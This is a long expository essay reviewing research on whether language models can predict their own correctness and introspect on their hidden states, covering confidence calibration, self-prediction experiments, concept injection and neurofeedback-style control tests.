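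Zakharova has another objection that does not depend on a lasting subject. People can be wrong about what they feel, but the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that they cannot be wrong about who is feeling it. It makes no sense for a hungry person to think "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that judges its temperature from a text lacks this immunity, because another system could have written the text. As Zakharova puts it, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" is a sensible question. She compares the model to a person who rereads a muddled paragraph and infers that they were anxious when they wrote it. They could infer the same about a stranger from the stranger's paragraph.

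This criticism of the temperature reports is convincing, but it depends on the source of their information. Reports based on hidden states may be less prone to the error, because those states belong to the computation that produces the report. If Gemma wrote "I made a mistake" about an answer by GPT-4o, it would be wrong about who had made the mistake. It would not make a similar error by writing "this answer looks doubtful to me" on the basis of its stored evaluation, because that evaluation happens in Gemma whoever wrote the answer.

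It is still uncertain whether "me" would refer to Gemma. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes that language models learn mostly from text written by people, in which "I" means the writer. A model could therefore have information about its own states without connecting it to the assistant whose words it produces.

Immunity may also be too strict a requirement. Zakharova acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether introspection always has it, and Shoemaker limited it to judgements that do not rest on inference. If Carruthers is right, people infer much of what they know about their own thoughts, so that knowledge would not be immune either. In that case, a model's lack of immunity would not show that it has no self-knowledge.

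### Whether a useful loop needs self-knowledge

A developer who wants fewer wrong answers can ignore most of this dispute. If high entropy tends to accompany wrong dates, running a search when entropy is high will correct some of them, whether or not the process counts as self-knowledge. Song and colleagues object that a self-report with no advantage over an outsider is no different in practice from an external evaluator, but external evaluators are useful too. If another model judges the answers equally well at the same price, the developer may prefer it because it is less likely to share the false belief that caused an error.

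The process that produces a report matters when conditions change. In the temperature experiments, putting the word "crazy" in the prompt was enough to change what the models reported. A confidence signal that depended on style could fail in the same way, for instance when a model states a false date in the sober tone of an encyclopaedia.

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes a related problem, in which whatever changes a model's internal state also changes its report directly. For example, training a model to take risks might also teach it that it is a risk-taker. Its description of itself could then be accurate without depending on the tendency it describes. If the model behaved cautiously in some unfamiliar situation, this learned description would be wrong, but a report that depended on the tendency itself could still be right.

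## Whether a model's confidence is about itself or about the question

Suppose a user asks two language models how likely they are to give the correct date of King João IV of Portugal's death. Both estimate 40% because questions about seventeenth-century kings look hard, even though only one has learned the date. That estimate may be sensible for language models in general, but it doesn't help the user choose between these two.

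Ordinary tests of confidence can fail to show whether a model's confidence is about itself or about the question. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a model that only recognises hard questions will be less confident about most of its own errors, and its AUROC may be well above 0.5. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) points out that researchers mostly judge confidence signals by how well they predict a model's own correctness. Researchers have to compare models with each other to find out whether the confidence is about the model itself.

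### A shared sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, to see whether each could judge its own ability to answer each question without first attempting it. Each model stated whether it could answer a question (yes or no) and also had to answer it. The questions came from six benchmarks covering facts, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming.

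Moran and Whiting first used factor analysis, which tests whether a few underlying quantities can account for many correlated measurements. Yes-or-no answers make this harder because models differ in how readily they answer yes. For example, two models could rank questions by difficulty in exactly the same order, but one answers yes to the easiest 80% and the other only to the easiest 30%. They would disagree on half the questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers would be only 0.33, even though the second model never answers yes where the first answers no. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which treats each answer as showing whether a continuous signal is above or below the model's threshold, and estimates how closely the signals agree. It would be 1 for these two models because they rank the questions identically.

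On the factual questions, one shared factor explained much of the variation in confidence, including about 55% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that the models had to answer without seeing the passages. The models seemed to agree on which questions were hard, and differed mainly in their thresholds. The mathematics and programming results had no such simple structure and didn't meet the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

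The shared factor was only a rough guide to which questions the models got right. On SQuAD, its correlation with a similar factor for performance was 0.59. This fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only questions on which the models differed substantially in both confidence and success. Some of the fall is automatic, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of both measures. Still, users would most want to know which model to trust on the questions that remain.

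The second test compared pairs of models to see whether a model that says it can answer a question does better than one that says it can't. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, which is positive if the more confident model tends to do better and 0 if there is no relationship. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath (olympiad-level problems), and 0.072 on MATH, an easier mathematics benchmark.

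Even these small values could arise without self-knowledge. Suppose one model says no to every question and gets every question wrong, while another recognises easy questions. Whenever the second model says yes and is right, it is both more confident and more successful than the first. The pair will get a high τ although neither model knows anything specific about itself. To remove this effect, Moran and Whiting looked at pairs with similar accuracy, and τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH. They conclude that Claude's reports about its own abilities fit Gemini's results about as well as they fit Claude's.

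They also calculated what τ would be if each model's confidence predicted its own results as well as it does, but the models had no shared sense of which questions were hard. They did this by shuffling the questions separately for each model while keeping its confidence and result for each question together. Except on MATH, the real values were well below the shuffled ones, so most of the models' ability to predict their own success was shared.

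The exception on MATH came from pairs in which only one model had special training in written reasoning. The median τ in those pairs was 0.129, while pairs in which both models were of the same kind showed no significant effect. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as the ability they were looking for, because the model has already done the task.

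That exclusion is reasonable for their purpose but fairly strict, because a person who tries a sum before saying whether they can do it has still learned something about themselves. The practical drawback of trying first is that a system has to attempt every problem, so it cannot save computation by choosing which ones to attempt.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes or no answer gives little information about how confident a model is. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 55% and one that estimates it at 95% may both say yes, and the pairwise test then records no difference in confidence. Moran and Whiting also collected each answer at a temperature of 0, so a model that would say yes 51% of the time looks the same as one that always would.

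Their follow-up found that the models' text contained more information than the models' verdicts. For each benchmark, they chose a typical model, asked it the confidence question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this with a simple classifier that counted features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as the words "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On MMLU-Pro's academic questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o's own verdicts. On legal questions, the classifier had 0.79, compared with 0.47 for Gemini Flash's verdicts.

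However, this extra information may be about the question rather than the model. On the legal questions, a classifier that used only the question text reached 0.66, which suggests that much of the improvement came from features any reader could see. Moran and Whiting also did not test whether one model's hesitations predict another model's errors equally well.

The average verdict of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than its own 20 verdicts did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group and 0.62 for the model itself. Averaging over many models cancels out their individual mistakes, so the group could do better even if each model had some private information. The group's advantage is therefore not strong evidence against self-knowledge. The pairwise test is more informative because it compares one model with just one other.

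### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Perhaps training has never required models to assess what they know. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, without writing out any reasoning. The test questions came from different categories than the training questions. For example, a model might be trained on other branches of medicine and tested on ophthalmology.

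Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their true accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73, but Yax and colleagues read this second figure from a probe trained along with the network rather than from stated confidence, so the gain isn't due to training alone. Still, a correlation of 0.73 shows that the trained system could predict a good deal about its performance.

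The more interesting question is what it had learned to predict. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option. They compared this with output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrated its probability on any one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

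Suppose the question about João IV has four options: 1656, which is correct, 1640, 1654 and 1683. Here are three ways a model might distribute its probability:

| Probabilities for 1656, 1640, 1654 and 1683 | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, the model reliably picks the year João became king, with exactly the same consistency as when it picks the right year. If a system used consistency as its confidence and lost 3 points for a wrong answer, both rows would be above the threshold of 0.75. The system would answer in both cases and almost always lose 3 points in the second.

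The trained models had much the same weakness. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was highly confident on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although a model that keeps choosing the same wrong option does far worse than that.

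In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the same model's confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when models trained on arithmetic took the science and medicine tests, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the datasets, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like those in training.

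Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge, because the model learns from its results which kinds of question it gets right, and an observer with the same results could learn this too. The comparison is helpful, but the part about consistency needs another test. Models may be consistent on many of the same questions, and the main experiments don't show whether one model could predict another's consistency just as well.

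### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known evidence that models have knowledge specific to themselves comes from an experiment in which they predicted features of their own answers, such as the second letter. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and had them reply at once, without written reasoning. To test whether a model had privileged access, Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

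On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability cannot explain the difference. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers stopped improving at about 35%.

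In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour. They then changed that behaviour by training the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any further questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept describing its old behaviour.

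Binder and colleagues suggest that the models work out the answer internally before reading off the letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

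*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents *Introspect-Bench*, a set of tests for the same ability in models without special training. Models had to predict a particular word of their own answer, or what they would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. They also had to identify which of several similar prompts had produced a text, and guess a secret word from clues they had written. On average, models did better on their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021).

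A model can outpredict the others more easily in this comparison than in the one by Binder and colleagues, because the others had not trained on examples of the behaviour they were predicting. One of the tasks also barely distinguishes the models, since they all guessed the secret word more than 90% of the time. The ethical dilemmas are more informative. GPT-5.2's prediction of where its reasoning would lead was closer to the actual result than its immediate answer was, so it had some information about its later decision that it did not use when it answered immediately.

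Later studies have often failed to find that models have an advantage in assessing their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and suggests that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is explaining its own behaviour. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, including stronger ones.

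In the largest of these comparisons, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about their general tendencies, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure or misuse a tool. Even when the models could read the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only weakly with their behaviour (0.24). The correlation was 0.28 when the same models answered about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when each model's behaviour was predicted by averaging what the other models had said about themselves.

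These results may be compatible. A network can compute a single word and one of its letters during its ordinary processing, but it cannot simulate hundreds of long conversations that way, so it has to rely on what it has learned about AI systems in general. If so, models have an advantage only for short answers that they can work out internally, which is much narrower than knowing what they are like.

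### Knowing the answer one will give and knowing whether it is right

A self-assessment loop needs more than perfect knowledge of the model's own answers. A model about to answer 1640 could correctly predict that the last digit will be 0 and still be wrong about the king. Binder and colleagues make the same distinction. The features they tested follow directly from the model's answer, but whether that answer is correct depends on facts the model can't access directly. Naphade and colleagues chose open-ended tasks with no known right answer, so their results don't concern correctness.

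Like semantic entropy, a model's knowledge of its own answers helps detect only the errors it makes when it is uncertain what to say. This fits the finding by Yax and colleagues that models could detect their own indecision on unfamiliar topics better than they could detect their mistakes.

Conversely, a system may predict its errors well without knowing anything specific to itself. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. On average, it predicted each model's success 2.2 percentage points better than a version trained only on that model's record, so the other models' records were evidently useful.

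### Questions on which models differ

Xiao and colleagues also compared self-prediction with prediction by another model. After training, Llama 3 70B predicted with 77.6% accuracy whether it would answer an academic question correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. The researchers take this and similar results as evidence that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answered 78.3% of such questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well as either model. The two accuracy figures alone are therefore weak evidence of whether Llama has such knowledge.

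A better test uses questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. If both models only recognise how hard a question is, neither should tend to be more confident on the questions that it alone gets right. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) with two models, A and B, which had the same design and size but had learned from different data. They trained each model to estimate, before answering a trivia question, whether it would answer correctly.

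| Average confidence | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer. To put a number on this, let $c_A^B$ be A's average confidence on the questions only B got right, and define the other terms in the same way. The self-specific part of confidence is then

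$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(c_A^A - c_A^B) + (c_B^B - c_B^A)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.055 + 0.068) \approx 0.06$$

If A were more confident than B about everything, the difference would cancel within the first bracket, and if both models found one set of questions easier, that difference would cancel between the brackets. So $S$ should be 0 if the models differ only in their thresholds on a shared scale of difficulty, at least when both respond to that scale equally strongly. A value of 0.06 shows that confidence had a small component specific to each model.

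The models might have learned to predict their own success from their results in training, as an outsider could. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's results. Model B predicted its own success better than model A predicted B's, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. Both models predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a similar test on newer models, using probes instead of stated confidence. One probe used a model's own hidden states, taken after it had read the question, to predict whether it would answer correctly. Another made the same prediction from a different model's hidden states. Across all questions, a model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because any two models were usually both right or both wrong,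 which happened on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

On the factual questions where the two models differed, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the other model's did. The advantage appeared from the early-to-middle layers onward, which suggests it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact. There was no advantage in mathematics, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends more on its structure than on what a particular model has memorised.

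The factual advantage was small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. On TriviaQA, the difference in AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers. The published figures imply that even the models' own probes scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, where 0.5 is chance. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. When the other model's hidden states show that it knows the answer, the first model usually knows it too, but on these questions it means the opposite. The result is still evidence that hidden states contain information specific to a model, but the gap may overstate how much a model's own hidden states help.

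A probe can also find information that the model never uses in its reports. Moran and Whiting's comparison of equally accurate models comes closer to testing the reports, and it found nothing in them specific to each model, but it relied on single yes-or-no answers. A more decisive experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers would choose models with the same overall accuracy, ask each question many times to rule out luck, and keep the questions that one model usually gets right and another usually gets wrong. The models would then state their confidence as a percentage before answering, with no chance to solve the problem first.

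The experiment would also need an outside model trained on the same record of results. Ideally it would resemble the model under test, since models that make similar predictions may have similar knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for this similarity and notes that Binder and colleagues did not. If each model were more confident on the questions it could answer, and the outside model could not predict this equally well, the confidence would be about the model. If the outside model did just as well, the model would have learned its strengths from its record. If neither model were more confident on its own questions, their confidence would only be about how hard the questions looked.

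## Whether models can detect and control their own internal states

An outside program can use a probe to find signs of error in a model's hidden states, even if those signs never affect what the model writes. But for the model to run a self-assessment loop by itself, its hidden states must be able to affect its behaviour. Asking the model ordinary questions is a poor way to test this, because researchers seldom know what an accurate report of a hidden state would be. With concept injection they do know, because they have put a chosen concept into the model's hidden states.

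### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested the method on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the hidden state at one layer just before the reply.
2. Subtracting the average hidden state for other words leaves a vector $v$ that represents bread.
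3. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. From just before the question until the end of the reply, a program adds the vector to the hidden state $h$ at the same layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In control trials, the researcher asks the same question and adds nothing.

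Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply made sense, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because adding the bread vector makes the model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it detects the injection. Once it has written the word, the model could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

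Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials, the publicly released models never reported an injection. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate is probably below 3% but may not be zero.

The 20% success rate depends heavily on the settings. Success peaked when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network, at strengths of 2 and 4. Weaker injections usually went unreported, and stronger ones made the injected concept dominate the reply. With "dust", for example, the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one. Opus 4.1 sometimes denied detecting anything but mentioned the concept anyway, as when it wrote that the ocean remained calm after an injection of "ocean". Abstract nouns such as "justice" worked best. Random vectors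 had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often than usual. Other models can fail this control. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Godet in which injection pushed Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as strongly when it was asked whether 1+1=3 as when it was asked about the injection. Godet later found that the model still beat chance on a detection task that had no yes-or-no answer.

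The explanation in the prompt also matters. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested that Opus 4.1 had detected the concept. A self-assessment loop would normally have to work without a warning that something might be wrong.

### Whether a model can recall what it meant to say

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can check its own answer. Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word, and Claude usually answered that it was an accident.

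Lindsey then repeated the test but added the bread vector to the hidden states for the original sentence, before the inserted reply. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intended more often and made up a reason for having thought of it. The vector for an unrelated word did not have this effect, and neither did the bread vector when Lindsey added it only after the reply. The model must therefore have used its earlier hidden states, and not just the visible text, to judge whether the word was its own.

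Those states may not represent an intention, though. The vector came from a prompt about bread, so adding it could make the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" look like a natural reply. The model was still able to copy the sentence correctly, so the injection had not overwritten the text, but it could have given the text a new association.

Either way, this kind of check can detect words that someone else inserted, but it will miss the model's own mistakes, because they match what the model was going to write.

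### How one model detects an injection

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, the same model in which other researchers found a stored confidence signal. They injected 500 concepts, mostly at layer 37 of 62, and broke the computation in later layers into features, which are units that each respond to a particular pattern.

Two groups of features seem to produce the reports. "Gate" features are active by default and push the answer towards "No". "Evidence carriers", which number in the hundreds of thousands, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each carrier responds to only some kinds of disturbance and suppresses the gates. If enough carriers are active, the push towards "No" weakens and the model reports an injection.

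The intervention experiments best support the part of this account that concerns the gates. When Macar and colleagues left the injected vector in place but returned the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection made Gemma report one in up to 25.1% of those trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Removing only the top-ranked carriers had little effect on detection, presumably because so many others serve the same function.

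Gemma responds to some injected disturbances whichever way they point. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between them in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered a report. That could not happen if Gemma reported a disturbance only because the vector happened to point towards "yes", since a vector and its exact opposite cannot both point that way.

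Models acquire this ability through training that comes after they learn to predict text. Before this later training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training, discrimination first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. In experiments by Macar and colleagues, DPO produced a detection rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When they trained the model only on the better responses, the false-alarm rate was 13.5 points above the detection rate. The subject of the pairs mattered little, since training on any one subject area they tried produced some discrimination.

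Training also seems to suppress models' reports of what they detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's hidden states, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. They then trained a single vector, added permanently to the network, to encourage accurate reports. On 100 concepts not used in its training, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. They think it mainly makes Gemma more likely to report what the network already detects.

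*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model, with 7 billion parameters, that was trained directly to report injected concepts and could also report ones that were not in its training data. This shows that developers can build a route from hidden states to reports, but not that models without such training use one.

### An ability that ordinary questions miss

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by injecting a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about the concept, so the model had to rely on the results it had stored for the earlier text. The text of that exchange was fixed in advance and contained no clue to the concept.

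When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model a plain question, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document that explained how a network can use its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

Results from other prompts make it doubtful that the accurate explanation helped by telling the model where to find the information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 combinations of question and document, and scored each by averaging the model's accuracy on trials with and without an injection, so chance is 50%. The accurate question with the explanatory document scored 70%. With the same document, a question that falsely said the researchers had retrained the model scored 84%. A vague question about whether any concept seemed especially salient, preceded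 by meaningless filler text, also scored 84%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

The better evidence for a hidden ability comes from inside the network. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the hidden states at intermediate layers into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in two much larger models. Even when these models reported no injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" probability in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in control trials.

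A developer who tests only a model's replies could therefore miss a signal inside the network. But part of this signal may be general uncertainty. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that an injection barely changed answers to simple factual questions, but made the model up to 25.8 percentage points more likely to say yes to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, these answers changed more than the answers about injection did.

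### Whether models know what they have detected

Lederman and Mahowald think models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, averaged over injection strengths, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

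Qwen's and Llama's wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", the guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected. If the models had partial access to the content, injecting "justice" should lead to guesses such as "law" more often than "apple".

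On this account, a model names the right concept mainly because the injected vector makes that word more likely while the model writes its answer. Other experiments by Lederman and Mahowald support this. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, correct naming dropped sharply. When they put the concept's name in the conversation beforehand, naming improved more than detection did. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 points. Macar and colleagues likewise found that detection and naming depend on largely different parts of Gemma.

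Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange, removed the vector, and then asked the model to choose the concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, the hidden states at layer 62 favoured the right answer in 99.9% of cases when it was "programming" and 89% when it was "death", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the design does not clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it. The objection is fair, since the earlier injection can leave traces that make the word more likely later. Choosing from nine options is also much easier than naming a concept unaided. These results show that the content remains in the network, but not that the detection mechanism uses it.

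Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen questions that resembled the injection prompt but should always get a "no". When they injected at one of the layers where detection worked well, Qwen reported the feeling of having hands 29% of the time. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Questions about its own state still got the most "yes" answers at the layers where detection worked well. Some of the effect therefore remains after this comparison, but a raw detection rate overstates it.

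Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from other disturbances. They added a condition in which they left the hidden states unchanged and put instructions in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. When Gemma 3 27B had to report either an injection or nothing, it reported an injection in 48.5% of these prompt-only trials, 10.9% of trials with a real injection, and none of the ordinary control trials.

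This version of the test may be unfair to the model. A prompt about being obsessed with apples does change the hidden states, and Gemma had no way of reporting that the change came from the prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore also gave models a third option. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Llama reported nothing | Llama reported an injection | Llama reported a manipulative prompt |
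|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added a manipulative prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama detected most of the injections but was about as likely to attribute the interference to the prompt as to the injection. When it reported interference, it chose injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a manipulative prompt, which may reflect some ability to tell the two apart. However, the results varied widely between concepts, and Singh and colleagues had picked the layer and strength at which the model did best. They conclude that the models may be responding to irregularity in general.

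Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can monitor itself without knowing where a disturbance came from. A person, for example, can notice that they keep thinking about apples without knowing that an advertisement caused it. The experiment is evidence against the claim that models specifically detect changes to their hidden states, but it leaves open whether models represent those states at all. Singh and colleagues also could not run it on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can alter those models' hidden states.

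In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that much of what looks like introspection can be explained without it. Shiller does not consider the question settled, but thinks it is now up to researchers inside the leading companies to show that their models are different. That burden of proof seems right, because outsiders have found competing explanations in every model whose internals they can examine, and a higher success rate in Claude would not by itself rule them out.

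### Whether models can control their hidden states

Most self-assessment loops control the model's output, for example by discarding an answer and running a search. A model that could also control its hidden states might correct an error earlier, perhaps by suppressing the association between João IV and 1640 before it affected the answer.

Lindsey tested a simple form of such control. Claude had to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials, the instruction was not to think about it. Lindsey then measured how closely the hidden states $h$ pointed in the direction of the aquarium vector $v$:

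$$\cos\theta = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In every model, the value was higher when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about them worked about as well as a direct instruction. Statements that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative way had much less effect, if any. In Opus 4.1, the concept faded by the final layer, so it did not change the sentence the model copied.

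These results show that an instruction can change what a model represents while its output stays the same. But the prompt named the concept, so the model could change its hidden states without finding out anything about them. Less capable models also tended to show a larger difference between the two instructions, which would be odd if the test measured sophisticated self-control.

A stricter test comes from neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their own brain activity. A typical subject watches a circle whose size depends on a brain scan and tries to make it larger without knowing what the scan measures. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues adapted this to language models. They gave each model example sentences with labels calculated from its own hidden states, then asked it to predict the label of a new sentence or to produce a sentence that would get a particular label.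 The models could do both to some extent, and the researchers concluded that the models could monitor and control their hidden states.

The labels, however, were closely related to the meaning of the sentences. Some came from a probe that separated moral from immoral actions, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you". A model that recognised this pattern could predict the labels without special access to its hidden states, and could produce a sentence with the "moral" label just by writing about something kind.

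Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still measured a definite direction in the hidden states, but one with no relation to morality. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's predictions fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. Other labels in the original study came from the direction in which the hidden states varied most. For these, simple classifiers given only the words of each sentence, before the network had processed them in context, matched or beat the model's own predictions.

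The classifiers show that a model could have done the original task without privileged access. The shuffled labels are weaker evidence that it lacks such access, because an arbitrary direction may be much harder to report than one the network uses, such as a signal of doubt.

Singh and colleagues raised the same problem for an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. A prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict, in three categories, how strongly its hidden states represented Paris or Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted the category for the true answer correctly 46% of the time. A classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome" reached 50%. The classifier had some advantage, because it learned from about 450 examples and the model from 30, but its result shows that much of the answer can be predicted from the names alone.

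### Feedback with a fixed sentence

Aoki and colleagues designed a version of neurofeedback in which the text could not reveal the target. They told a model to maximise a score but to reply with the same sentence every time. After each reply, a probe calculated the score from the model's hidden states, for instance by giving up to 100 points for positive sentiment. The model received only the score after each of the 50 turns.

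For comparison, the researchers ran other sessions that rewarded the opposite quality or gave random scores. With sentences from film reviews, the hidden states became more positive over the 50 turns in all three kinds of session, even when the score rewarded negativity. Without the other sessions, they could have mistaken this drift for control.

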